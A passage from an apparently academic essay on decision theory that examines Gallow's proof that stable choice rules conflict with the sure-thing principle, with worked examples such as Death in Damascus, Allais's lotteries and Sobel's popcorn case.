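On that supposition, the bottom row of the table disappears and the remaining probabilities in each column have to add up to 1. If she takes A, the chances of 2/6 and 3/6 become 2/5 and 3/5. If she takes B, 1/6 and 2/6 become 1/3 and 2/3. If she takes C, 3/6 and 1/6 become 3/4 and 1/4. The expected values, in dollars, are:

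| Expected value | Given that she takes A | Given that she takes B | Given that she takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 2/5 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Take B | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Take C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk-neutrality condition now lets us treat these expected amounts as the known contents of boxes filled by a perfect predictor. We need this step because C does worse than A and B only on average. If the dollar is in B, for example, A is as empty as C. After the replacement, A and B always contain at least 25 cents and C always contains nothing, so A and B both uniformly dominate C.

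C is therefore irrational, and A and B, which tie, must both be rational. By the assumption about the menu, both must remain rational when C is removed. But without C, only the first two columns are left. A is then worth 2/5 or 1/3 of a dollar, and B is worth 3/5 or 2/3. B's lowest value exceeds A's highest, so B uniformly dominates A. This makes A irrational, which contradicts the conclusion that A must remain rational.

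The equilibrium rule meets the other conditions of the theorem, so it has to violate the weak principle. In the original decision, the only equilibrium gives each box a probability of 1/3, and the rule ranks all three as tied. On the supposition that the dollar is not in C, the only equilibrium is certainty of taking B, because C never has the highest expected value and B is better than A as long as she takes only A or B. The rule therefore ranks B above A, where the weak principle requires a tie. Evidential decision theory also ranks all three boxes as tied in the original decision and B above A on this supposition, with scores of 2/3 for B and 2/5 for A. So does the improvement rule, which scores B at 1/3 and A at −1/5 when it compares them on this supposition.

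An agent who follows causal decision theory and starts with a 1/3 probability of taking each box ranks A and B as tied throughout. If she supposes that the dollar is not in C, her probabilities become 5/12 for A, 3/12 for B and 4/12 for C, which makes A and B worth 50 cents each. This tie depends on her 1/3 probability of taking C, which is certain to be empty on this supposition. If she rules out taking C and keeps her other two probabilities in proportion, A is worth 37.5 cents and B 62.5 cents.

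## Which premise of the proof could be given up?

Gallow concludes that we must give up either stable advice or the sure-thing principle. He sees only these two options because he takes his other assumptions for granted. Someone who doubts one of those assumptions could hope to keep both stable advice and the principle.

Gallow proves the result twice, and an objection to one proof may not apply to the other. The two-box proof uses the full principle. In that proof, whichever box the agent takes, there is a small chance δ that the dollar is in box A regardless of any prediction. The three-box proof uses only the weak principle, which concerns acts with the same outcome. Gallow doesn't work through the alternatives, and the rules and calculations used to test them here are his only where credited to him.

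### Events that the choice gives no evidence about

Gallow's principle, the causal version, covers every event that the choice doesn't cause. A narrower, evidential version covers such an event only if the event is equally probable given each act, so that choosing an act provides no evidence about it.

The evidential version blocks the rescaling lemma. The lemma adds a tie that is possible only if the agent chooses A, and the evidential version doesn't apply to that tie. A tie that is equally likely whatever she does shrinks every column by the same factor, so it can't make a lopsided table symmetric. The evidential version also blocks the three-box proof, because the probability that the dollar is in box C is 1/6, 3/6 or 2/6 depending on which box she takes.

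Evidential decision theory and the improvement rule for two acts both keep the evidential version of the full principle. Let e be the probability of E given either act. On each rule, A's lead over B is the difference between their scores, and

lead overall = e × (lead supposing E) + (1 − e) × (lead supposing not E)

If the acts tie supposing E is false, the second term is zero, so the overall lead has the same sign as the lead supposing E. In the two-box example with δ at 10%, A's evidential lead is 1 supposing the dollar is in A regardless, and 0.1 overall. A's lead on the improvement rule is 2 under the same supposition, and 0.2 overall.

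The equilibrium rule still fails. The chance δ is the same whichever box she takes, so even the evidential version requires A to rank first, but the rule permits either box. Arntzenius's theory fails as well, since there is only one equilibrium and it gives both boxes positive probability.

The other two rules don't entirely avoid the problem. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor is right 50.04% of the time, and that there is an even chance, whatever the agent does, that the $1,000 is counterfeit and worthless. If it is counterfeit, taking or refusing it makes no difference to the outcome. If it is genuine, evidential decision theory ranks taking it first by $200. Overall, however, the theory ranks refusing first by $300, because refusing is evidence that the million is there even when the notes are fake. Evidential decision theory therefore violates the evidential version of the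 weak principle.

The improvement rule for two acts keeps both, but Gallow's extension to three acts does not. In the circle of boxes P, Q and R, his method ranks P above R, because P beats Q and Q beats R by more than R beats P. If there is also an even chance, independent of her choice, that P and R are empty and taking Q costs $1,000, the order of P and R shouldn't change, because they have the same outcome in that event. But Q now loses to both, leaving only R's narrow win over P, so R ranks first.

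Decision theorists have long disputed whether the evidential restriction is reasonable. Jeffrey wanted states to be independent of acts, and he hoped to formulate decision theory without causal notions. In one attempt to do so, he used arguments for choosing ratifiable acts. Joyce argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006) that valid arguments of this kind tacitly presuppose causal decision theory.

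Pearl calls Jeffrey's restriction "overkill". The restriction would make the principle useless in medical studies where, for example, educated people are more likely to seek a treatment. Konek's *Bringing philosophy and IP into conversation* (2024) still lists the choice between causal and evidential independence as a problem for decision theory.

Many examples don't help to answer this question. Konek describes someone who can pay 10 for protection that will probably save him from a loss of 400. Not paying is better by 10 whether or not the loss occurs, but paying makes the loss much less likely. Both versions exclude this case.

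The causal and evidential versions differ on the traveller whose fate a fair coin settles on some days. A coin day is 80% likely if he goes to Aleppo and 20% likely if he goes to Damascus. He should disregard coin days under the causal version, but under the evidential version he may treat the fact that going to Aleppo indicates a coin day as a reason to go there.

Someone who judges each act by the beliefs she would have if she chose it already thinks that the evidence her choice gives her matters, so she has a reason to prefer the evidential version. A causalist can reply that the traveller should disregard coin days because his choice makes no difference on them, however much evidence it gives him. The restriction is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the outlook behind the stable rules that benefit from it.

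### Known amounts and expected amounts

Gallow assumes that, for a risk-neutral agent, a stable rule treats expected amounts like known ones, so only the table of conditional expected values matters. The fact that many people are risk-averse doesn't undermine this assumption, because a decision theory has to advise risk-neutral people too, unless their attitude is itself irrational. To reject the assumption, one must say that even risk-neutral people may treat two decisions differently when their conditional expected values are the same.

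A rule that measures each act by its expected shortfall from the best act in each state does this. Take the following values:

| V | K₁ | K₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the probability of K₁ is 0.5 given A and 0.05 given B. If she chooses A, she has a 50% chance of falling short by 2, so her expected shortfall is 1. If she chooses B, she has a 5% chance of falling short by 10, which is an expected shortfall of 0.5. The rule ranks B first. Multiplying the matrices gives:

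| Expected value | Given A | Given B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.9 |

If a perfect predictor fills two boxes with these amounts, whichever box she takes is the better one. So each box has a shortfall of zero, and the rule ranks the boxes equally.

The rule therefore violates Gallow's assumption, but it also violates the weak principle. We can add a state in which A and B have the same outcome. We give it a probability of 80% given A and zero given B, and we reduce the other probabilities given A in proportion. A's expected shortfall then drops from 1 to 0.2, while B's stays at 0.5. A now ranks first, although B ranks first if we suppose that the new state doesn't obtain.

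A better rule for choosing between two acts, A and B, weights each state K by the square root of P(K given A) × P(K given B), then scores each act by the weighted sum of its values. In the lopsided Death in Damascus, the weight is √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6 for Death being in Damascus and √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.24 for Death being in Aleppo. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, Aleppo scores 6 and Damascus about 2.4. The rule uses only V and P, so its advice doesn't depend on the traveller's forecast.

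If every state is possible given each act, this rule satisfies the full principle in its causal version. Supposing E divides P(K given A) by one number and P(K given B) by another, and these two numbers are the same for every state K in E. All the weights in E therefore change by the same factor, so the comparison between A and B within E stays the same. A's overall lead over B is again the sum of its leads supposing E and supposing not E, each multiplied by a positive number.

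This shows that the two-box proof needs the assumption about expected amounts. But the rule is not a good one. When a predictor is certain to be right, each state is impossible given one of the acts, so every weight is zero. The rule then ranks a box that always contains $2 equally with one that always contains $1. With a third act, the weights also depend on the probabilities of the states given that act, so adding a very bad act can reverse the ranking of the other two. The weighting also seems to have no motivation apart from avoiding the theorem.

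### Leaving some options unranked

Philosophers who think that a rule may leave two acts unranked can reject the second step of the two-box proof. Supposing the predictor filled the boxes, the table is symmetric, so A is at least as rational as B if and only if B is at least as rational as A. Gallow infers a tie because he assumes that at least one of these claims must be true, but without that assumption they can both be false. The sure-thing principle then does not apply to the boxes, because it covers only acts that tie supposing the event is false.

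For example, a rule could rank A at least as high as B only when A's expected value is at least as high in every column of the table. Such a rule ranks two acts only when causal decision theory would rank them the same way whatever the agent expected to do. Its ranking never changes as she changes her mind, and it satisfies the full principle. It ranks taking the thousand dollars above refusing it, but it doesn't rank Aleppo against Damascus, or one of Amelia's two envelopes against the other.

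The three-box proof mostly still works. By symmetry, none of the three boxes is more rational than another, whether they tie or can't be compared. The weak principle then implies that neither A nor B is more rational than the other, supposing the dollar isn't in C. If an act is rational when no other act is more rational, A and B are both rational on that supposition. Gallow's assumption about the menu implies that A must still be rational once the agent removes C, which is worse than both. But without C, B's lowest expected value is higher than A's highest, so A is irrational.

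Gallow calls an act rational only if it is at least as rational as every other. This definition avoids the contradiction, but only because neither A nor B is rational when they can't be compared. An agent who wants guidance will prefer the other definition, and will then have to reject Gallow's assumption about the menu as well. The rule that compares columns violates that assumption, since it permits A when C is available only because A would have been the better of the two if she had taken C, which she has no reason to do.

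Giving up transitivity instead doesn't help with the two-box proof, because it never compares more than two acts.

### Acts that are worse than everything else

The two-box proof uses its dominance assumption only once, to conclude that if the dollar is certainly in box A, taking box B is irrational. Even evidentialists accept this conclusion. A rule that permitted taking the empty box would fail at a much easier decision than those that motivate the search for stability.

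The three-box proof also assumes that removing an act that is worse than all the others doesn't change which of the others are rational. Causal decision theory violates this assumption in Three Doors. But a defender of stable rules gains little by rejecting it too, because the rescaling lemma doesn't rely on any assumption about dominance. A stable rule that keeps the weak principle and Gallow's other assumptions must still rank Amelia's $1 and $2 envelopes as tied.

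### Keeping the principle and the instability

A causalist can accept every assumption of the two-box proof except stability. But she must be willing to act on her present ranking, because first deliberating until she reaches equilibrium, as Joyce requires, would violate the full principle.

The following table compares the rules in choices between two acts.

| Rule | Weak principle, causal | Full principle, causal | Full principle, evidential | What else it gives up |
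|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, on present beliefs | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Stability |
| Evidential | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps | Nothing |
| Improvement | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps | Nothing |
| Equilibrium | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks | Nothing |
| Shortfall | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps | Expected amounts treated like known ones |
| Square-root weights | Keeps, if every state is possible given each act | Same | Same | Expected amounts treated like known ones; dominance under perfect prediction |
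| Better in every column | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Totality |

The stable rules that philosophers actually defend all give up the causal version of the full principle.

### Dominated plans

The best-developed argument about the price of giving up the principle comes from the debate about attitudes to risk. Its standard example is due to the economist Maurice Allais. An agent will receive one of a hundred numbered tickets, and must first choose between two lotteries. Solomon gives their prizes in units of value:

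| Prize | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky lottery | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Safe lottery | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky lottery has the higher expected value, 1.09 against 1. But under Buchak's risk-weighted theory with the squared weighting r(p) = p², it scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so it ranks below the safe lottery, which scores 1. If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing in either lottery, the risky one scores 0.02 and the safe one 0.0121, so the order reverses. Only the payoffs on tickets where the lotteries agree have changed, and under Savage's axiom that should not affect the ranking.

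In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues that such preferences can lead an agent to adopt a dominated plan, one that does worse in every state than another plan she could have followed. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses the argument using a character, Rhoda, who has the squared weighting.

The argument works with Solomon's prizes. Before choosing a lottery, Rhoda is offered a bonus of 0.005 to find out whether her ticket is in the range 1 to 11. If she learns that it is, the risky lottery scores 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65 and the safe one scores 1, so she will take the risky one. If she learns that it isn't, both lotteries pay 1. She can therefore foresee that accepting the information amounts to taking the risky lottery plus the bonus, which scores 0.9951 before she learns anything about her ticket. The safe lottery scores 1, so she turns the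 information down and takes that lottery. If she had accepted the information and still taken the safe lottery, she would have received 1.005 whatever her ticket.

Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when an available plan dominates it, but denies that Rhoda does this. Rhoda is a sophisticated chooser, meaning that she predicts what she will later prefer and treats this as fixed. She can't choose the better plan at any single time, because she can't now choose what she will do later. Briggs objects that a plan can be available even if it isn't available at any single time, since Rhoda can perform each step.

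Buchak replies that people who favour sophisticated choice usually regard an agent as a series of selves at different times, each of whom can influence later selves only as she might influence other people. We don't usually call either of two people irrational when each responds sensibly to the other and they end up with a result that both like less than some alternative. On this view, we shouldn't call two of Rhoda's selves irrational for doing the same. Those who think of her as a single agent extended over time can instead recommend resolute choice, adopting a plan and sticking to it. A resolute Rhoda accepts the bonus and takes the safe lottery.

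Both replies have a drawback. Buchak concedes that her theory can't be combined with both sophisticated choice and norms that apply to the agent over time. Resolute choice requires Rhoda to take the safe lottery after learning that her ticket is between 1 and 11, even though the safe lottery then scores 1 and the risky one scores 1.65.

### Simplifying a decision

Briggs also argues that Rhoda loses a useful way of simplifying decisions. Her example is someone deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. An expected-value maximizer can replace the outcomes in which the yogurt is cursed with their average, do the same for the remaining outcomes, and then compare two numbers instead of six. Rhoda can't always do this, because the weight she gives to an outcome depends on how it ranks among the others.

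Buchak answers that Rhoda can still simplify her decision by grouping outcomes that are next to each other in value. The cursed yogurts are worth −50, −45 and −30, and the others 10, 15 and 30. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so she can assess the two groups separately. She can't divide the outcomes by whether there is a topping, because the values with and without a topping overlap. Buchak suggests that this may not be bad, since the buyer ought to be thinking about the curse. She admits, though, that Rhoda has a harder time than someone who maximizes expected value.

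### How much carries over from risk

Rhoda's choice of lottery gives her no evidence about her ticket, so she violates even the evidential version of the sure-thing principle. Evidential decision theory and the improvement rule for two acts satisfy the evidential version of the full principle, and they rank the risky lottery first in both of Allais's choices.

But Briggs's argument does apply to them when the choice is evidence about the event. Take the traveller whose fate a coin sometimes decides, and add a gift worth 1 that he will receive only in Damascus. Each cell gives the scores for Aleppo and Damascus, in that order:

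| Rule | If he learns it is a coin day | If he learns it is an ordinary day | If he learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 5, 6 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Improvement | −1, 1 | −11, −9 | −3, −7 |

Under both rules, he goes to Aleppo if he doesn't know what kind of day it is, but he would go to Damascus if he found out, whatever he learned. Suppose someone offers him 0.5 to find out, and only his final destination is evidence about the kind of day. If he is a sophisticated chooser, he knows that he will go to Damascus if he accepts. Under evidential decision theory, accepting is therefore worth 2.5, while refusing and going to Aleppo is worth 4. The improvement rule also favours refusing, with a value of −3.5 compared with −6.5 for accepting. So he refuses, although accepting and then going to Aleppo would have been better by 0.5 in every state.

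Causal decision theory can't rank Damascus first on both suppositions and Aleppo first overall if all three rankings use the same forecast. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes another case of choices over time in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. He draws only a modest conclusion from it, because for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average. Choosing a dominated plan is a more serious fault, since the plan does worse in every state, not just on average.

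The traveller can also use Buchak's replies. He can say that his later self will decide where to go, or he can resolve to go to Aleppo and keep to it. But he can't use her reason for allowing the preferences. She thinks the value of an act depends on how its possible outcomes fit together, including how bad the worst of them are. The traveller may be indifferent to risk. He prefers Aleppo because going there is evidence that it is a coin day, and the debate about risk doesn't address whether that is a good reason.

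The complaint about simplifying decisions mostly no longer applies. Evidential decision theory and the improvement rule use only conditional expected values, so someone who follows them can average over any group of states, including the yogurts with a topping, as long as she does so separately for each act she might choose. But she can no longer ignore an event merely because her choice would make no difference if it happened. She must first ask whether choosing one act rather than the other would make her more confident that the event will happen. For most events, such as rain on a picnic, it plainly would not, and she can ignore them as before.

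## What does a stable rule gain and lose when you are unsure what you will choose?

An agent who gives up the sure-thing principle to keep a stable rule gets advice that doesn't depend on her forecast of her own choice. The value of that independence depends on how good a forecast she could otherwise have used. Her opinion about what she will do may be vague, or she may not know what it is. Some philosophers deny that she has any such opinion while she is still deciding.

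### Can someone who is deciding have act probabilities?

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) asks what someone would pay for a bet on her own choice. Suppose she prefers red wine to white, and a bet pays 10 if she chooses red. She can take the bet and choose red, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 10. If that price measures her probability, she is certain that she will choose red. Levi also holds that an act is an option for her only while she thinks she might do it. White wine is then no longer an option, and the same argument removes the irrational acts from every other decision, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the chooser has a probability for choosing red.

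Rabinowicz replies in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that the agent's willingness to take the bet and the red wine together doesn't show that she would take the bet by itself. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that someone who considers the bet by itself no longer treats the wine as hers to choose, so she isn't deliberating about the wine.

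In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and betting. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but the chance to win a million dollars by doing so would keep him awake. The bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure, and so does a bet on one's own choice. He adds that someone who is certain she will choose rationally may still have to deliberate to find out which act is rational. Levi concedes that his argument depends on the link with betting. Without it, he says, an agent may have probabilities for her own acts, but they are useless to her in deliberation.

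The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who defended the same thesis in the 1970s, also argued that act probabilities are useless because an agent chooses the act she likes best, however likely she thinks she is to choose it. Hájek answers that causal decision theory uses act probabilities when the choice is evidence about the state. Spohn's premise holds for evidential decision theory but not for causal decision theory, so a causalist has no reason to accept it.

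It is also hard to believe that people lose their opinions about what they will choose when they start deliberating. Hájek points out that a diner who is still deciding can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) helps to explain how this is possible, observing that a decision gives a person a view of her future based on her reasons, whereas a prediction is based on evidence of what is likely. A traveller who knows his own habits can therefore be 95% confident that he will go to Aleppo without having decided to go.

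If Levi is right anyway, the causalist loses more than the act probabilities. Rabinowicz points out that the agent can't have a probability for any event that her choice is evidence about. In the lopsided Death in Damascus, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 60% if the traveller goes there and 10% if he goes to Damascus. Let h be his overall probability that Death is in Aleppo, and a his probability of going there. Then

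h = 0.6a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.5a

If the man gives Death a 35% chance of being in Aleppo, he must give himself a 50% chance of going there. If he has no probability for going to Aleppo, he has none for Death being there, and causal decision theory can't rank the cities.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, claims that causal decision theory does not force agents to predict their own acts. This is true of the formula, whose only probabilities are those of the states. But a traveller who has those probabilities and P can calculate his act probabilities. Joyce's other claim is a better defence: a deliberating agent can have beliefs about her own acts, and any plausible account of agency needs such beliefs.

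A stable rule needs only V and P. Levi thinks the theories compatible with his thesis are those that evaluate an act by the probabilities of its consequences given that the agent does it.

### A spread, a range and a hidden number

Suppose the traveller does have an opinion about what he will do, and gives probability a to choosing Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth 9 − 5a and Damascus 1 + 5a, so causal decision theory ranks Aleppo first when a is below 0.8 and Damascus first when a is above 0.8.

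He may be unsure how strongly he is inclined towards Aleppo. Say he thinks it 75% likely that he is the sort of person who has a 75% chance of going there, and 25% likely that he is the sort who has a 99% chance. His probability of going to Aleppo is then the average:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.81

Expected value is linear in a, so using 0.81 directly gives the same result as averaging each city's value over the two possibilities, namely 4.95 for Aleppo and 5.05 for Damascus. Causal decision theory therefore ranks Damascus first, although Aleppo ranks first on the more likely view of his character. A precise spread of this kind is ordinary uncertainty about what he will do. The calculation assumes that, given his choice, his inclination is no further evidence about Death.

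His opinion may instead be imprecise. He may be willing to say that his probability of going to Aleppo is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, but not that any figure in that range is better than another. At 0.7 Aleppo leads by 5.5 to 4.5, and at 0.9 Damascus leads by the same amount. Causal decision theory has no verdict unless the causalist adds a rule for choosing with a range of probabilities. Rabinowicz discusses one, due to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, that selects the act with the highest minimum expected value:

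| Range for a | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 4.5 to 6 | 4 to 5.5 | Aleppo |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 | Tie |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 4.25 to 5.5 | 4.5 to 5.75 | Damascus |

The added rule gives him an answer, but that answer depends on the exact endpoints of his probability range. Levi proposed a different rule, which keeps every act that ranks first on at least one probability in the range, then selects the one whose worst outcome is best. All three ranges include probabilities above and below 0.8, so both cities pass the first test. The worst outcome in each is death, so Levi's rule allows him to go to either.

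Some philosophers think a rational person never has imprecise probabilities. The forum summary *subjective probabilities should be sharp* sets out Adam Elga's argument that nobody has acceptably explained how such probabilities could guide choice. Elga imagines someone being offered two bets, one after the other, on opposite sides of the same event. Each bet wins $15 or loses $10, so taking both guarantees $5. He thinks a rational person can't refuse both, but someone whose probability for the event ranges widely seems free to refuse each in turn. If Elga is right, the traveller should settle on a single probability, and causal decision theory will then rank the cities. But the traveller may have no good reason to settle on 0.79 rather than 0.81, even though his destination depends on which he picks.

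The traveller may also have a definite act probability without knowing what it is. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that people are imperfect at identifying their own probabilities, and that nobody can reliably feel the difference between .523924357 and .523924358. Much larger differences can also escape notice. If a is 0.82, Damascus leads by 5.1 to 4.9, and if it is 0.78, Aleppo leads by the same amount. A traveller who can't tell which of these probabilities is his doesn't know which city causal decision theory recommends.

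Isaacs and Levinstein think that a decision theory should use such hidden facts. In their example, Jane's probability for rain is 1/2, but she is only 50% confident that it is. Someone offers her a bet that wins $2 if her probability for rain is not 1/2 and loses $1 if it is. The bet has a positive expected value, but given her actual probability for rain, she is bound to lose. They conclude that she should judge her options on the supposition that she has the beliefs, values and options she actually has, whether or not she knows what they are.

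A causalist could similarly say that the traveller ought to act on his true value of a. That may be a fair standard for assessing him, but he cannot deliberately follow it. Spencer and Wells would find it inadequate because they think a standard of rational choice must be able to guide the person choosing.

A stable rule gives the same answer whether a is spread out, imprecise or hidden. The improvement rule, for example, scores Aleppo at −2 and Damascus at −8 in all three cases. But a stable answer isn't always informative. The equilibrium rule permits both cities in every case.

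### Advice that looks worse now

The drawback of a stable rule is that its advice may look bad given what the agent currently believes. Suppose the traveller is 95% confident that he will go to Aleppo, and so thinks it 57.5% likely that Death is there. Aleppo is then worth 4.25 to him and Damascus 5.75, yet both the improvement rule and evidential decision theory rank Aleppo first. A causalist will object that these rules send him to the city where he thinks he will probably die, and that they do so by ignoring evidence he already has.

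The breakdown of the 5.75 suggests a reply:

EV(Damascus) = 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 1 = 5.7 + 0.05

Almost all of the value of going to Damascus comes from the possibility that the traveller is going to Aleppo. If he goes to Damascus, that possibility is gone and the trip is worth 1. A companion whose journey Death had not tried to predict could use the traveller's forecast and should go to Damascus, but the traveller can't act on it without making it false.

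He also has some control over this evidence. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* argues that an agent's beliefs about her available acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create new evidence by making up her mind. The 95% describes him before he has decided, and he replaces it by deciding on Damascus.

A stable rule also ignores less evidence than the complaint suggests. Suppose the traveller's confidence comes from a ticket to Aleppo that he bought a month ago, and that Death may have seen him buy it. The ticket is evidence about Death even if the traveller changes his mind, so P should reflect it. Suppose he now thinks that if he went to Damascus, there would be only a 40% chance of Death being there. Damascus then scores 2 on the improvement rule and overtakes Aleppo. The rule leaves out only evidence that bears on Death's location through what the traveller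 will do.

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) gives a harder case. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so he has decided to stay in his seat. He believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly to notice, if and only if there is some left. He is highly suggestible, so he is nearly sure that he will go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences him. If he went, that would be an almost certain sign that there was popcorn.

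Sobel describes the outcomes only as very good, very bad and so on, but numbers make the conflict clear. Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, and staying is worth −3 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. Suppose also that the probability of popcorn is 99% if he goes and 1% if he stays, and that he is 99% confident he will stay. He therefore thinks there is only about a 2% chance of popcorn.

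| Rule | Go | Stay | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −9.6 | −0.1 | Stay |
| Evidential | 9.8 | 0.0 | Go |
| Improvement | 12.8 | 9.8 | Go |

Both stable rules require him to go and fetch popcorn that he is 98% sure isn't there. Sobel thinks he clearly should stay, and many people will agree.

A defender of stability can question the 99%. Going is a sign of popcorn because the signal would have caused him to go. But if he goes because he is following a decision rule, he would have gone whether or not the signal appeared, so his going is not evidence of popcorn. If he knows he follows such a rule, the probability of popcorn is 2% whatever he does, and both stable rules then rank staying first.

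This answer doesn't work in a variant Sobel also mentions, where a reliable predictor manages the cinema and stocks popcorn only when he expects to sell it. Going to buy popcorn is then a sign that there is some, whatever the man's reason for going. But this variant is much like the case of the cake, and it is less clear that the man should stay in his seat.

### Acts the agent is certain she won't choose

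As with Amelia's envelopes, certainty can leave P incomplete. If the traveller is certain that he will go to Aleppo, his probability of going to Damascus is zero. The usual definition of a conditional probability would divide by that zero, so it leaves probabilities conditional on his going to Damascus undefined. If Levi is right that no act has a probability, the definition supplies nothing in P.

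Hájek has long argued that the usual definition is wrong. If someone has no probability at all for choosing red wine, the probability that she chooses red given that she chooses red should still be 1. He prefers to treat conditional probabilities as primitive, which means starting from them instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. For any fixed condition, they must behave like ordinary probabilities and give the condition itself a probability of 1. The usual definition survives as a multiplication rule for any state K and act B:

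P(K and B) = P(K given B) × P(B)

When P(B) is zero, both sides of the equation P(K and B) = P(K given B) × P(B) are zero, whatever P(K given B) is. So the traveller can be certain of going to Aleppo and still think there is a 90% probability that Death would be in Damascus if he went there. Rabinowicz suggests a similar solution for those who accept Levi's thesis. An agent may have probabilities for consequences given her acts but none for the acts themselves, as long as probabilities for the acts could be added consistently.

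Khan reports that Huttegger's model of deliberation uses continuity instead. When an act has zero probability, the model gives a probability conditional on that act the value it approaches as the act's probability shrinks towards zero. For example, if the conditional probability is 90% when the traveller has a 10% chance of going to Damascus, and still 90% when he has a 1% chance, the model also sets it at 90% when he has no chance of going.

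Both remedies supply a number, but the number is not always suitable. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who will be rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose. She sensibly decides to keep them open. If she closes them, it will probably be by accident, so the probability of a reward given that she closes her eyes is high. A rule that uses this probability will recommend closing them, although she can't choose to close them by accident.

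The traveller's figures can go wrong in the same way. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that he will set out for Aleppo but join the wrong caravan and end up in Damascus. Death doesn't foresee such mistakes, so if the traveller makes one, there is only a 40% chance that Death is in Damascus. If the traveller has a 20% chance of choosing Damascus, the possible mistake hardly matters, and the probability that Death is in Damascus given that he ends up there is 89%. If his chance of choosing Damascus falls to 0.1%, he would most likely end up there by mistake, and the probability drops to 48%. Damascus then scores 0.3 on the improvement rule and Aleppo still scores about −2, so the advice has reversed because he became more confident of going to Aleppo.

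In this example, the remedy is to describe the act as choosing to go to Damascus, not as ending up there. Schwarz shows that suitable descriptions are generally hard to find. A description that includes too much may reveal facts the agent doesn't know, and one that includes too little may cover acts she could not have chosen. Good descriptions are especially important for a stable rule, because a bad one can make the rule depend on the agent's forecast again through P.

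### When deliberation changes P

Even when the acts are well described, the advice stays fixed only if P does. P stays fixed under Joyce's free method of updating but not under his constrained one. Joyce associates the free method with a libertarian view of the will, on which the agent thinks the state doesn't limit what she may come to expect of herself. He associates the constrained method with a compatibilist view, on which she sees her act as partly an effect of the state.

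As it does for the would-be assassin, the constrained method can reverse stable advice in the lopsided Death in Damascus. Imagine 100 travellers, half of whom go to each city. Death waits in Aleppo for 35 of them, and 30 of those 35 go there. He waits in Damascus for the other 65, of whom 20 go to Aleppo. These numbers give the familiar 60% and 90%. Now suppose our traveller holds 30/35 and 20/65 fixed and grows more confident that he will go to Aleppo:

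| His probability of going to Aleppo | Death in Aleppo, given that he goes there | Death in Damascus, given that he goes there | Improvement scores: Aleppo, Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% | −2, −8 |
| 62% | 79% | 79% | −5.7, −5.7 |
| 70% | 87% | 66% | −7.5, −3.2 |

The advice changes from Aleppo to Damascus when his confidence passes 62%, and evidential decision theory's advice reverses at the same point. An agent who updates like this gains little from a stable rule.

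Deliberation could also alter P in the way that Eells described for the smoker who notices a craving. His argument, as Khan explains it, covers any case where a common cause lies behind both the act and the state. In Death in Damascus, this could be the traveller's type of mind, which Death consulted when he made his appointment. Eells assumes that such a cause can influence the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of these. Given T, the cause makes no further difference to how likely the act is:

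P(act given T and the cause) = P(act given T and no cause)

If the agent knows that T is true, the act is as likely with the cause as without it. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so the act is no longer evidence of the cause or of the state the cause produces. Noticing one's own inclinations can also change them. Sobel describes Eells's agent as recalculating much as Skyrms's does, but with evidential values, until her probabilities and inclinations stop changing.

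If the process removes the correlation completely, the traveller learns nothing about Death from his choice, so the causal ranking no longer depends on his forecast and is stable without a special rule. But, as Gallow argues, people often know too little about their own motives for the process to do this.

Even after the correlation is removed, the answer depends on the remaining state probabilities. In the cinema, an agent who follows evidential decision theory leans towards going, notices this, and becomes more confident that there is popcorn. Sobel points out that the correlation may then fade, leaving the agent nearly certain that there is popcorn, although he started out nearly certain that there was none.

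Khan applies Huttegger's version of this process to a traveller who starts in Damascus. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying 0, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1 from either value. Let u be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and w the probability that he is there given that she flees. The evidential value of staying is 10u and that of fleeing is 9 − 10w, so they are equal when u + w = 0.9. As she deliberates, she becomes more likely to choose the act with the higher evidential value. Meanwhile, u and w move towards each other until her choice is no longer evidence about where Death is.

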